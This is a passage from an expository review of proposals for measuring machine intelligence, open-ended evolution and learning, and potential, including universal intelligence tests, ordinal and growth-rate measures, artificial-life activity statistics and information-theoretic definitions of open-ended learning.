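Oddly, though, the final score does not include the level that the subject reached. If a subject's level settles, whether at level 5 or level 50, the gains and losses after that must roughly cancel. On a long test, two very different subjects could therefore end up with similar averages. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe suggest looking at how the results vary with level, but only as extra information. For comparing subjects, the level might well be more informative than the average.

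### People against a learning program

The C-test, an earlier test based on the same mathematics, asks people to continue series of letters, such as a, d, g, j, and grades each series by a computable relative of Kolmogorov complexity. *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone* (Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2012) reports that people's scores correlated highly with their results on an ordinary IQ test. But other researchers then showed that fairly simple, specialised programs could do reasonably well on some IQ tests, so success on such questions was poor evidence of intelligence in a machine.

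The new test was supposed to do better, and Insa Cabrera (2011) set out two checks for it in *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, a master's thesis from the same project. A standard learning program should get coherent results, and the gap between people's scores and the program's should match the real difference in their intelligence.

Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, gave a simplified version to 20 staff and PhD students from a university department. Each subject moved among three to nine coloured squares on a screen. Two other symbols, named Good and Evil by the researchers, moved in a repeating pattern and left positive and negative rewards. Nobody told the subjects which symbol was which. The test had seven exercises, with 350 moves in all, and its difficulty did not adapt to the subject.

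The program tested used Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings in each situation. It averaged 0.259 and the people averaged 0.237, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both did worse as the patterns became more complex, with correlations of −0.44 for the program and −0.26 for the people. The test apparently measured difficulty of some kind, but its scores did not distinguish university researchers from a short program.

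The experiment's design may explain some of this. The sample was small, and Insa-Cabrera and colleagues had tried 400 settings of Q-learning to find the best one for this kind of task. They still thought the main problem was that the test was not general enough. Harder exercises might not have helped the people, who already found some of the complex patterns very difficult.

The choice of environments probably matters more. People grow up among others, and much of what they are good at involves dealing with other people. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had already noted that a randomly generated environment has almost no chance of containing intelligent beings. They also cited a study in which young children and chimpanzees did about equally well on physical tasks, but the children did much better on social ones. A test that samples mostly short programs will leave out most of what gives people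 their advantage.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo later concluded that the prototype did not measure intelligence properly, even if testers could use it on any kind of subject. They judged the test by their existing belief that people are more intelligent than Q-learning, much as early thermometer makers checked their instruments against the sense of touch. That is a reasonable way to start, but if researchers keep adjusting a test until people win, they can no longer learn anything from that result.

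### Whether the number includes potential

Universal intelligence gives credit for learning. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to get a reward of 0.9 in every step with one that explores for 80 steps, averaging 0.2, and then gets 1 in every step. After 100 steps the first has a total of 90 and the second has 36. The second overtakes it after 640 steps and stays ahead. Because the final formula caps total reward, each environment determines how much early success counts relative to late success. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe expect most environments to give most of their rewards early, which would favour hasty agents.

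So the score includes one kind of potential, what an agent will learn to do from experience in an environment, but not what the agent could become if somebody changed it. The rule π is fixed from the start and covers every possible history, so if engineers retrain a neural network or give it more memory, the formula treats the result as a different agent with its own score. The formula doesn't account for how likely the change was or how long it took. For the same reason, it leaves out the formation of agents and goals, which Weinbaum and Veitas want to count as intelligence.

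Someone who wants the score to reflect potential also has to decide what counts as the agent. An untrained network together with its training procedure can learn, so it might score well. The same network without the procedure would score about as badly as a random agent. A trained network that can no longer change might do well in familiar environments and poorly elsewhere.

Legg and Hutter deliberately leave computing resources out of their measure. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they argue, nobody would call it more intelligent than a person because its brain was smaller. That seems right about the rat, but Hernández-Orallo and Dowe object that ignoring time makes intelligence look easier to build than it is, since an agent could take as long as it liked to try every possibility. They suggest giving both a timed and an untimed version of the test, to distinguish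 slow subjects from unintelligent ones. François Chollet, an AI researcher, goes further and defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Computing resources are especially hard to ignore when measuring potential, because a system that needs a billion years to learn something will not learn it in any sense that matters to us.

The formula is least useful for measuring how far a system could go. Every score is below 1, with AIXI at the top, so endless improvement would have to appear as smaller and smaller gains. Some theorists have tried to avoid this limit by using non-Archimedean number systems, which contain infinitely large quantities. Leike and Hutter also show that a program can score arbitrarily close to AIXI by following a huge table of AIXI's actions for the first k steps and then repeating a single action forever. If k is large enough, later rewards barely affect the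 score, so an agent that stops developing at step k can score almost the same as one that never stops.

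## Whether ordinary numbers can represent growth without limit

Alexander (2020) argues in *The Archimedean trap* that removing the cap on universal intelligence scores may not be enough to make room for endless growth, even though numbers go on forever, because of a property of the real numbers. These are the ordinary numbers on a number line, including fractions and numbers like π.

### Steps that pass every height

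Enough steps of the same size, however small, will pass any target, however far away. This is the Archimedean property of the real numbers: for every r > 0 and every y, there is a whole number n with nr > y.

Adding songs or computer programs together makes no sense, so Alexander restates the Archimedean property using only the relation "significantly less than". He calls a collection Archimedean if every infinite sequence of its members, each significantly greater than the one before, eventually significantly exceeds any given member. The real numbers meet this definition if "significantly less" means less by at least some fixed amount r.

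Suppose that A₀, A₁, A₂ and so on are an endless series of agents, each significantly more intelligent than the one before, and that agent B is significantly more intelligent than all of them. Suppose also that whenever one agent is significantly more intelligent than another, it must score at least r higher.

1. A₁ must score at least r more than A₀, A₂ at least 2r more, and Aₙ at least nr more.
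2. B's score is a definite number, so it is above A₀'s by a definite amount, d.
3. By the Archimedean property, some n makes nr larger than d.
4. That Aₙ scores higher than B, although B is significantly more intelligent.

So no such scoring exists. If r is 1, A₀ scores 0 and B scores 1,000, then A₁₀₀₁ scores higher than B. If B scores a million instead, a later A still overtakes it.

The proof works even if B isn't better than the others, as long as none of them is ever significantly better than B. Measurement theorists already knew this condition. Bosi, Estevan and Zuanon (2024), in *Partial representations of orderings*, call it regularity and describe it as a well-known requirement for any score with a fixed threshold. Alexander mainly adds the application to intelligence.

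Scores can still put the agents in the right order if we give up the fixed gap between them. Let Aₙ score 1 − 2^(−n) and let B score 1. Then A₀, A₁ and A₂ score 0, 0.5 and 0.75, but A₉ and A₁₀ score about 0.9980 and 0.9990, so they differ by less than 0.001. A test with an error of 0.01 could not distinguish A₇ from any later agent, or from B. We could restore equal gaps by counting how many times the distance to 1 has halved, which gives Aₙ a score of n, but then B has no finite score.

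Alexander shows that some flattening of this kind is unavoidable, because scores that keep rising but never pass B's must converge. He suggests that this might help explain why cognitive tests correlate less with each other among people of high ability, since small errors would exceed the shrinking differences. This explanation is speculative and doubtful, because there are only finitely many people, and any finite ranking can be scored with equal gaps.

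### Theories that keep getting stronger

The clearest actual case comes from mathematical logic. Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Adding the axiom "T₀ is consistent" to Peano arithmetic (T₀) gives a new theory, T₁. Adding "T₁ is consistent" to T₁ gives T₂, and so on. Each new theory proves the consistency of the one before, which the earlier theory could not.

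Let U be Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that all the Ts taken together are consistent. U proves the consistency of every T, so it is above the whole series, and the process can start again from U. Therefore, no real-valued score for logical strength can rise by at least the same positive amount at every such step. The example is convincing because "significantly stronger" has an exact meaning here that doesn't depend on a score.

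Alexander argues that traditional reinforcement learning, which trains an agent with numerical rewards, will probably not produce an artificial general intelligence. Such an agent should at least be able to attempt to write strong theories, and real-number rewards cannot reflect how strong those theories are. That conclusion goes too far, since people learn a great deal from teachers who mark everything out of ten.

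He does show that a finite stand-in for an infinite reward can mislead an agent. For example, a red button might always pay 1, while a blue button pays an infinite reward, but only on its 1st, 2nd, 4th, 8th press and so on. If the designer replaces the infinite reward with a million, then after the blue button's 1,048,576th press, its next payment is another 1,048,576 presses away. Pressing the red button that many times pays more than a million, so the red button looks better. But an agent misled in this environment could still learn well in many others.

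### What the theorem leaves standing

Ordinary numbers can always record which of two programs is ahead. Every program is a finite string of symbols, so we can list all programs one after another. If we also have a ranking of them, we can give the first program on the list a score of 0, then give each new one a fraction between the scores of its neighbours in the ranking, or a score above or below all the existing scores if it has a neighbour on only one side. There is always another fraction between any two, so every program can get a score. The theorem therefore affects only how large the gaps between programs are.

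*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends that before choosing a scale, researchers check whether comparisons between systems are transitive and repeatable, then prove what kind of scale those facts support. The paper also discusses whether the ordering breaks down if one system wins at some tasks and loses at others. That seems the more pressing worry for today's systems, because the Archimedean theorem doesn't prevent us from assigning numbers to any finite ranking. We could score ten thousand ranked systems from 1 to 10,000. The theorem matters when we consider how far a system could improve, because the series of improvements may have no end.

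Even there, it applies only if intelligence has the same structure as logical strength, which Alexander calls plausible but does not prove. The philosopher Protagoras promised a student daily improvement, and Alexander jokes that if both lived forever, the student could get significantly better every day without ever catching up with his teacher. But if "significantly" means by some fixed amount of intelligence, the student must eventually overtake him. Any other meaning would have to be defined, which logicians have done for theories but nobody has done for minds.

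Alexander and Hibbard (2021) reply in *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* that it would be hard to show that intelligence lacks this structure. That is fair, but the premise is still a conjecture.

### Counting past infinity

If the conjecture is true, one response is to replace ordinary numbers with ordinals, which continue the counting order past all the whole numbers. The ordinal ω comes after 0, 1, 2 and so on, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2, and eventually ω·2, ω² and far beyond. The agents A₀, A₁, A₂ could have levels 0, 1, 2, with B at ω. However, ordinals don't follow the rules of ordinary arithmetic. For example, 1 + ω equals ω, and 5 and ω have no average.

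*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Alexander, 2019) defines such a measure for an agent that takes no actions and receives no rewards. The agent spends eternity listing facts it knows, as if in an empty room. Its intelligence is the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal for which it recognises a notation.

The notations are programs. A program that prints nothing stands for 0. A program that prints only notations stands for the smallest ordinal above all the ordinals whose notations it prints. So a program that prints the program for 0 stands for 1, and one that prints the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on forever stands for ω. An agent that recognises only the notations for whole numbers has level ω, and if it also recognises one for ω, it has level ω + 1. To get much further, an agent must notice a pattern in all the earlier constructions and go beyond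 it. Alexander conjectures that each such step takes more intelligence than the last.

However, he describes an agent that accepts a very large ordinal because a trusted mathematics professor vouched for it. One piece of testimony could thus raise an agent's level enormously, even if the agent made no jump itself.

One theorem about this measure is that agent A has a higher level than agent B if A knows B's code and knows that B believes only truths. A can write a program that prints every notation B recognises. Because B is truthful, A knows that this program is itself a notation for an ordinal larger than any that B's notations represent. A sequence of ordinals cannot decrease forever, so there is no endless chain of agents in which each one knows the code and truthfulness of the next.

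Alexander takes this as evidence against an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever more intelligent machines. A designer would presumably know its creation's code and make sure the creation was truthful, which would make the designer the more intelligent of the two. He allows one exception, in which two designers write separate parts of the code and keep them secret from each other.

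The conclusion depends on giving the designer unlimited time. A programmer can write a chess program that beats her, even though she could work out each of its moves by hand if she lived long enough. Her slowness doesn't lower her score on a measure that ignores time, but most people who ask whether machines could outgrow their designers care a great deal about speed. Real designers may also be unable to establish that what they built is truthful.

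The measure cannot serve as a practical test. The tester would have to order the agent to state every fact it knows in a small formal language, cut off its senses and wait forever. A single false statement would disqualify the agent. The tester would also need to recognise valid notations, and no program can list all of them without including invalid ones.

### An opponent with more computing time

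Hibbard's measure still uses whole numbers, but unlike universal intelligence, it does not give most of the credit for easy tasks. In *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* (2011), Hibbard also objected that universal intelligence counts rewards from the first step, before the agent has had time to learn.

Hibbard measured intelligence with a guessing game. In each round, a predictor and an evader both choose 0 or 1 without seeing the other's choice, and the predictor wins if the choices match. The predictor passes against an evader if it wins every round after some point. Hibbard sorted evaders into levels by how much computing time they may use, and defined an agent's intelligence as the highest level at which it passes, as predictor, against every evader.

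Either side can beat the other if it has enough extra computing time. A predictor with enough time can simulate all the evaders of a given level, base its predictions on the first one that fits the game so far, and rule that one out when a prediction fails. An evader with still more time can simulate that predictor and do the opposite. Every level therefore has a predictor that can reach it, but any predictor whose own computing time stays within the limits on Hibbard's list will fail at some level.

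Hibbard also gave a more realistic version for machines with a limited number of internal states. It records how long the agent takes to learn as well as the level it reaches. Even this version would take a lot of computation to run, because an evader with ten states has about 10²⁶ possible rule tables, although many produce the same behaviour.

Alexander and Hibbard prove that no program can calculate the original version's score, or even tell in every case which of two predictors scores higher. For example, a weak predictor might always play 1, while a second plays 1 until a chosen program stops running and then plays like a strong predictor. The second scores higher only if the chosen program eventually stops, and no general method can determine whether a program will stop.

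The measure's units are also uneven. Under the ordering Hibbard suggested, going from level 99 to 100 allows evaders one more computing step per round, while going from 150 to 151 allows n more steps in round n. Sufficiently good predictors all score infinity, so the measure cannot rank them.

### Other ways to label growth

In their joint paper, Alexander and Hibbard separate two ideas in the original measure. The first is to judge a predictor by how fast the running times of the evaders it beats can grow. The second is to label those growth rates with whole numbers from a list, which is only one of several ways to label them.

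Growth rates behave like logical theories. Running times of n, n², n³ and so on each grow faster than the last, and 2ⁿ eventually outgrows them all. Alexander and Hibbard prove that no real-valued score can cover all functions on the whole numbers if faster growth always means a higher score and the scores have no upper limit. If such a score existed, we could pick functions scoring above 1, above 2, above 3 and so on, and combine them into a function that eventually outgrows every one of them. Its score would have to be larger than every whole number, which is impossible for a real number.

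| Label for running times | Example of a result | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered list | 150: beats all evaders that use fewer than 50n steps | Steps of equal size; any ranking beyond the list |
| Big-O classes | Beats all evaders whose running time is at most a multiple of n² | A single number |
| Slow-growing hierarchy of ordinals | ω²: beats all evaders that use fewer than n² steps | Ordinary arithmetic; any ranking beyond a chosen ordinal |

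Big-O classes, which computer scientists already use to describe how running time grows, are probably the most useful of these. A tester can report an agent's class without claiming that one class is a particular distance from another. But all these variants measure skill at one guessing game. Alexander and Hibbard acknowledge that an agent could be good at the game and poor at other things, and they compare using it as a measure to judging intelligence by a chess rating. They chose prediction partly because it has no ceiling. For any predictor, someone can build another that beats the same evaders and at least one more.

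Researchers have also tried the hyperreal and surreal numbers, two larger systems that contain infinite quantities. These make finer distinctions between growth rates, but the method relies on a free ultrafilter, which mathematicians can prove exists but cannot write down.

### Letting environments vote

The same object can also be used to compare agents without scoring them. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) treats environments as voters, each voting for whichever of two agents earns more total reward in it, or for a tie. A win by 10,000 counts no more than a win by 0.00001, because multiplying all of an environment's rewards by a positive number doesn't change the task.

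Ranking agents by majority vote among environments can produce a cycle. If three environments rank three agents A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then most rank A above B, most rank B above C, and most rank C above A. An ultrafilter avoids this by specifying which sets of environments are large enough to decide a comparison, with the rule that the overlap of two deciding sets is also a deciding set. With finitely many environments, we can keep taking overlaps until one environment remains, and that one decides every comparison. With infinitely many, there are ultrafilters in which no single environment decides everything. These are called free ultrafilters, and each of them ranks all agents consistently.

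The ranking still depends on the choice of ultrafilter, as universal intelligence depends on the reference machine, and different ultrafilters can put the same two agents in opposite orders. The ranking can also fail to reward an agent for combining skills. Suppose one agent does well only in environments whose first observation is an even number, and another only in those where it is odd. An agent that looks at the first observation and then copies the right specialist would do well everywhere. But it ranks level with one of the specialists, because either the even environments or the odd ones form a winning set.

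Alexander says that the method is useless for concrete calculation. More computing power would not solve this, because under a free ultrafilter no finite set of environments can determine how two agents rank. One agent could beat another in each of the first million environments and still rank below it, so no test that anyone could finish would be evidence about the ranking.

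## Definitions and simulations of open-ended learning

Nobody can watch a process forever, so researchers have tried since the 1990s to work out from limited data whether a process will keep producing new things. This work began in artificial life, a field in which researchers simulate living systems. According to *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019), they use the term "open-ended evolution" for the continuing inventiveness of nature.

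### Counting what persists

Random mutation can produce new genotypes without end, but most of them are useless. In *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (1998), Bedau, Snyder and Packard therefore measured how long each new thing lasted, because useful innovations tend to survive longer than useless ones.

In one method, each component of a system has a counter that goes up by one for each time step the component exists. A component might be a genotype in a simulation or a family of species in the fossil record. If a system contains three genotypes that have existed for 50, 30 and 10 steps, its diversity is 3 and its mean activity is 30. Another statistic, new activity, includes only components that have just lasted long enough to suggest they are useful.

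Some useless genotypes last a long time by luck. To allow for this, Bedau and colleagues paired each simulation with a "neutral shadow". The shadow has the same mutation rate and the same timing of births and deaths, but the individuals that reproduce and die are chosen at random. They subtracted the shadow's activity from the simulation's, then sorted systems into three classes.

| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Example |
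|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no adaptive activity | Bounded | Zero | Zero | Any neutral shadow |
| 2: bounded activity | Bounded | Positive | Bounded | Echo at some settings |
| 3: unbounded activity | Unbounded | Positive | Bounded | Fossil families |

Echo is John Holland's simulation of agents that fight, trade and swap genetic material. With almost no mutation, it had only one genotype at a time and did no better than its shadow. With very high mutation, almost every child had a new genotype, so no good genotype could spread. Useful genotypes accumulated at moderate mutation rates if agents interacted often and needed a lot of resources to stay alive, but diversity stayed bounded at every setting. *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* reports that Tierra, a simulation of self-copying computer programs, did not reach the unbounded class either. The fossil record reached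 it in two data sets, one of 7,111 families and the other of 3,358 families of marine animals.

The fossil result is less secure than the simulation results. Bedau and colleagues had no shadow for the biosphere, so they assumed that any family that left fossils must have been well adapted. The classification also depends mainly on rising diversity, and part of that rise may come from having more fossils to study from recent periods than from older ones, a bias palaeontologists call the pull of the present.

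Diversity counts as "unbounded" here only if the highest diversity so far, divided by the time elapsed, stays above zero in the limit. If diversity grew as the square root of time, it would reach 1,000 after a million steps and a million after a trillion steps. It would keep growing forever but still count as bounded, because diversity divided by time would approach zero.

### Why the simulations levelled off

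*A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems* (Bedau, Snyder and colleagues, 1997) looked at two simpler simulations. In one, called Bugs, agents live on blocks of food that measure three squares by three. A successful agent hops around its block in a fixed cycle, and longer cycles can feed more agents. There are up to 10³² possible genotypes, but a block has only nine squares, so no cycle can visit more than nine. In a run of a million steps, the population made at least three major improvements in the first 200,000 steps and then drifted among equally good genotypes.

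The other simulation, Evita, contains self-copying programs on a grid. A program can gain an advantage only by copying itself faster, and most of the improvement came near the start.

Bedau and colleagues thought the main thing missing was new niches. In nature, a forest gives climbing animals somewhere to live, and those animals then support predators and parasites. Nothing an agent did in Bugs or Evita created a new niche. Adding more resources did not seem to change the pattern much, and Bedau and colleagues expected that larger grids and longer runs would not either.

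*Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) notes that most artificial evolutionary systems reach a plateau in complexity. At least one system, a simulated world called Geb, has met the criteria for unbounded evolution based on activity statistics. Its designer responded by looking for weaknesses in the test.

One weakness is that researchers must decide what the components are before counting them, so if evolution produces a new kind, the statistics will reflect it only through its effects on the old kinds. *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) defends the classification as the best method available, but notes that the method cannot distinguish innovations that build on earlier ones from those that do not. This distinction matters for intelligence because a student who learns calculus after algebra has made a different kind of progress from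 one who memorises another list of dates.

### A score for recurring patterns

López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*, proposed a measure that doesn't require anyone to pick out components. They tried it on networks of nodes that are each on or off and that switch according to the states of other nodes. Biologists use such networks as simple models of how genes regulate each other. With fixed rules and finitely many states, a network must eventually repeat itself. López-Díaz and colleagues wanted a score that would be low for a network stuck in one cycle, low for noise that never settles, and high for a network that keeps finding new lasting patterns. Their score is

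Ω(T) = (1/T²) × Σ dⱼkⱼ

where T is the number of steps observed, dⱼ is how long the network spends in the j-th repeating episode, and kⱼ is the number of states in that episode's cycle.

The formula rewards long cycles more than variety, which isn't quite what they wanted. A network that spends a million steps in a single cycle of 10 states has a sum of 10 million, and dividing by a million squared gives a score of 0.00001. A network that spends 1,000 steps in each of 1,000 different 10-state cycles has the same sum, and so the same score, although it has passed through a thousand patterns instead of one. If there is a limit to how long the cycles can be, the score falls towards zero as T grows, however many cycles the network visits.

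López-Díaz and colleagues present Ω as a diagnostic for a limited period and say it depends on which variables the researcher records. If a hidden variable distinguishes two states that look the same, a process may seem to be repeating when it isn't.

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, call this measure syntactic open-endedness and describe it as a test of whether novelty keeps exceeding what a fixed, finite description could generate. That description seems too strong for a score computed, in these experiments, on networks whose nodes and possible states were fixed in advance. However, they treat the score only as evidence that novelty persists, and they combine it with other measures. In their view, full open-endedness also requires a system to change which variables matter to it, as animals did when they evolved new senses.

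### Surprises that an observer can learn from

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness through an observer who tries to predict what a system will produce next. The products might be aircraft designs, scientific papers or strategies for a game. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting product T after studying the first t products. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

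- **Novelty:** for every t and every later T, there is some T′ after T with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- **Learnability:** whenever t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T).

So an observer who stops studying will always find some later product harder to predict, but more study makes any given product easier to predict. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a student who knows only Newton's mechanics. She would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, but reading the earlier work would help her predict the later work.

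Static on a television fails the novelty condition because once an observer has learned the overall mix of dots, no later picture is harder to predict than the last. If someone keeps switching the television to unrelated random patterns, the surprises may continue, but this fails the learnability condition because studying old channels doesn't help predict the next one. A finite puzzle, such as the set of all articles on a narrow subject, also fails the novelty condition because someone who reads them all will eventually understand them and find nothing new.

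However, some kinds of noise meet both conditions. One example is a counter that moves one place left or right at each step, depending on a coin toss. The best prediction of its future position is its present position, and the expected squared error equals the number of steps in between. An observer who has watched 10 steps has an expected squared error of 90 for step 100 and 190 for step 200, so the counter is novel. After 50 steps, the expected squared error for step 100 falls to 50, so the counter is also learnable, and the definition classes it as open-ended for as long as it runs.

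Hughes and colleagues could reply that nobody cares where the counter is, since in their account the observer's choice of error measure represents what she finds interesting. But then separating invention from noise depends largely on that choice, much as the choice of tasks determines the result of an ordinary test.

Whether a system is open-ended also depends on what the observer can learn. A mouse may find every new aircraft design surprising but will never understand any of them. An engineering student can be surprised and learn, while an alien with vast knowledge of aircraft may understand everything and find nothing new. A program that teaches itself Go can be open-ended for an expert. For an average player, it may stop being open-ended once it improves so much that its moves are too strange to learn from. An oracle who already knows perfect play will never be surprised by it.

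Specifying the observer makes the definition testable, because experimenters can measure how well particular people predict a system's products. Hughes and colleagues also suggest that all reasonable observers might eventually agree if their predictions come to approximate Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that favours simple explanations. Solomonoff induction, like universal intelligence, is uncomputable and depends on a reference machine.

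Even for one observer, the definition only classifies a system as open-ended or not, so it can't be used to rank two open-ended systems. Hughes and colleagues add a time horizon, which provides a rough number. Their example is AdA, an agent trained on a huge range of tasks in a simulated 3D world. It kept acquiring surprising new abilities, but the novelty began to level off after about a month of training, so they call it finitely open-ended with a horizon of about one month.

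### The information that a reward requires

The coin-tossing counter shows that a system can surprise an observer without getting better at anything. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, criticize definitions based on novelty and learnability for this reason. They ask instead how much an agent has to know about its environment to earn a given reward.

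They work with bandit problems, named after slot machines. At each step, an agent chooses an option and receives a reward, which may include random noise. The rewards depend on hidden facts, θ, which stay the same throughout. The designer doesn't know θ but starts with a probability for each possibility. The bit-equivalent of a reward level ρ is

B(ρ) = the minimum of I(θ; A), over all ways of choosing an option A with expected reward of at least ρ.

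I(θ; A) is the mutual information between the hidden facts and the choice, or how much the choice reflects those facts. Zhu and Van Roy measure it in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Strictly, B(ρ) is an infimum, a value that choices may approach without reaching.

Suppose one of two levers gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, and each is equally likely to be the good one. Choosing at random earns 0.5 on average and requires no information. Always earning 1 requires knowing which lever is good, which is one bit, or 0.69 nats. Earning 0.75 on average requires only about 0.13 nats, so the first half of the possible improvement needs less than a fifth of the information.

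Zhu and Van Roy judge an agent over time by converting its expected reward at each step to its bit-equivalent and averaging the results up to step T. An environment is open-ended if some agent can make this average grow at least in proportion to T, and an agent that does so achieves open-ended learning.

Most standard bandit problems do not meet the definition of open-ended learning. With 1,000 options, the bit-equivalent can never exceed the natural logarithm of 1,000, about 6.9 nats, because that is enough information to specify any of the options. The agent may learn far more information than this. For example, if there is no noise and an option's reward is 0.3718…, a single try reveals infinitely many digits, but almost none of them help the agent decide what to choose.

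Having infinitely many options doesn't help if they are unrelated. Suppose each option's average reward is an independent draw from the same distribution. After T steps, the agent has tried at most T options, and the untried ones all look alike. Knowing the best of the first T options would be enough to do at least as well as the agent, and specifying that option takes at most log T nats. This limit grows far more slowly than T, from about 13.8 nats after a million steps to 27.6 after a trillion.

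Other standard problems fail because the agent cannot gather information fast enough. If the rewards depend on a fixed number of hidden quantities and the noise is normally distributed, each new observation mostly refines what the agent already knows, and the total information grows roughly with the logarithm of time. Standard problems with smoothly varying rewards fail similarly, because the details left to learn matter less and less.

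### An environment with no last lesson

Zhu and Van Roy constructed an environment that does qualify, called the insatiable linear bandit. We can picture it as an endless row of switches, each with a hidden value drawn from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 1. At every step, the agent turns on any finite set of switches and receives the sum of their values, plus noise. About 16% of the switches have positive values, but a switch chosen at random loses 1 on average, so the agent has to learn which ones have positive values.

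An agent that knew the first 1,200 switches perfectly would turn on only the good ones and earn about 100 per step. Zhu and Van Roy prove that every unit of expected reward requires at least two nats of information, so a reward of 100 requires at least 200. About 525 nats are enough, because recording which of the 1,200 switches are good takes that much. The agent can always earn more, but only by learning about more switches.

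Thompson sampling, a popular learning method, fails here. It draws a random guess about θ that fits the evidence so far and acts as if the guess were true. In any such guess, about 16% of the infinitely many untried switches look good, so the method would turn on infinitely many, which is not allowed. Restricting it to a very large number of switches doesn't help, because the switches that look good by chance are still worth −1 on average. With 10,000 untried switches, it would lose an average of nearly 1,600 on them in a single step. Restricting it permanently to a small number also fails, since 100 switches can never yield a bit-equivalent above 69 nats.

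The agent succeeds if it gradually considers more switches. Zhu and Van Roy divide time into rounds, each twice as long as the last, and have the agent consider a number of switches proportional to the length of the round. The reward per step and the bit-equivalent then both grow roughly in proportion to time. They also prove that no agent can achieve faster growth in this environment.

Rewards with no upper limit are not enough for this to work. If the unrelated options in the earlier problem have normally distributed values, the agent can keep finding better ones forever, but the log T limit still applies.

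Endless growth doesn't require unlimited rewards either. Zhu and Van Roy change the environment so that the sum of the switches determines the probability of winning a prize of 1. A 99% chance of winning requires at least 7.8 nats, and 99.99% requires at least 17. The minimum rises by about 1.4 nats each time the chance of losing halves, and a good agent can keep halving it at a steady pace. Its bit-equivalent can therefore keep growing steadily forever, even though its reward never exceeds 1.

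This is the most exact measure of open-ended learning so far. In a given environment, it can show which of two agents is ahead and by how many nats, a unit of information. But the number depends on the rewards and on the designer's starting probabilities, and Zhu and Van Roy define it only for bandits, where an agent's choices never change the situation it faces next. It also measures how much an agent must know without distinguishing between kinds of knowledge. An agent in the insatiable bandit learns the same sort of fact about one switch after another. Weinbaum and Veitas, who want intelligence to include the formation of new goals, would see little intelligence in that.

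Requiring growth in proportion to time is also a choice, and it resembles the strict meaning Bedau and colleagues gave to "unbounded". An agent whose bit-equivalent grew with the square root of time would fail the test, even though it would keep improving forever in a way that required new knowledge.

### What a finite record can show

All these definitions of endless growth refer to an infinite future, but every record is finite. A record can't prove that a process will keep producing new things, because another process could match it up to the last entry and then repeat itself forever. A long period without novelty doesn't prove that a process has stopped producing them either, because something new could appear the next day.

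Hughes and colleagues' definition requires both learnability and novelty. Learnability has to hold in every case, so one clear exception refutes it, although finding the expected error may require many copies of the system. Novelty requires only that something harder to predict will eventually come, and no finite record can confirm or refute that.

The evolution of life is the best-known example of an open-ended process. Bedau and colleagues noticed that its fossil curve for total activity resembles the early part of the curve for the Bugs simulation, before that curve levelled off. Someone who saw only the first fifth of the Bugs run might have concluded that it was open-ended. Bedau and colleagues concede that the whole fossil record might also show only an early phase of growth, although they think it more likely that life keeps creating new niches.

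Knowing how a process works can show whether it is open-ended when watching it can't. The cycles in Bugs can never visit more than nine squares, because a block has only nine. Zhu and Van Roy proved, without running their bandit, that it is open-ended, but the proof relies on an infinite supply of switches, which no physical machine has. Even complete knowledge of the rules may not be enough. López-Díaz and colleagues cite a theorem that, for a broad class of complexity measures, evolution can be strongly open-ended only if no algorithm can decide in every case whether a state is adapted.

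Every real system has limited matter and energy, so it makes more sense to ask how far away the limit is and what sets it. Experimenters can test a suspected limit by raising it and seeing whether the plateau moves. AdA could handle a wider range of new environments when it was given a larger network or more training tasks, which suggests that both had limited it. Extra resources made little difference in Bugs and Evita, so their rules probably set the limit.

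## Defining and testing potential

AdA's makers might describe the improvement that came with a larger network as a discovery about AdA's potential, or as the result of building a second, better agent with the same name. To choose between these descriptions, we need a more exact definition of potential and a rule about which changes a system can go through and remain the same system.

### How soon, how likely and in what surroundings

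Hernández-Orallo and Dowe find that a machine's chance of attaining an ability, and how quickly it does so, depend on which environments it is likely to encounter.

A simple way to write this down, for a subject s, an ability a and a deadline t, is

Potential(s, a, t) = Σ w(e) × P(s attains a by t in environment e), summed over the environments e

where w(e) is the probability of meeting e. Suppose Anna has a 90% chance of learning to read music within a year if she has a teacher, and a 20% chance if she has only books. Ben has a 60% chance either way. If half of all pupils get a teacher, Ben has more potential, at 0.6 to Anna's 0.55. If 80% do, Anna has more, at 0.76. Universal intelligence scores depend on weights in a similar way, but those weights come from an arbitrary choice of reference machine, whereas a music school can count its teachers.

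The tester also has to choose a deadline. Hernández-Orallo begins his chapter on development with a remark by the psychologist Charles Spearman, who had compared general intelligence to energy and then thought that power, or energy divided by time, might be a better comparison. To avoid picking one deadline, a tester can plot the probability of success against time and compare whole curves, though two curves may cross, in which case the ranking still depends on the deadline.

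Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also distinguish permanent potentials from temporary ones, which they called transitory in an earlier report, *Potential Properties of Turing Machines* (2012). The distinction is useful because a system can lose abilities and possibilities as it develops, so a claim about potential needs a starting date as well as a deadline. People forget languages they once spoke, and someone who takes up the violin at sixty has almost certainly missed the chance to play in a major orchestra. A computer that could have become almost anything will learn nothing more if the first program it receives makes it ignore all later input.

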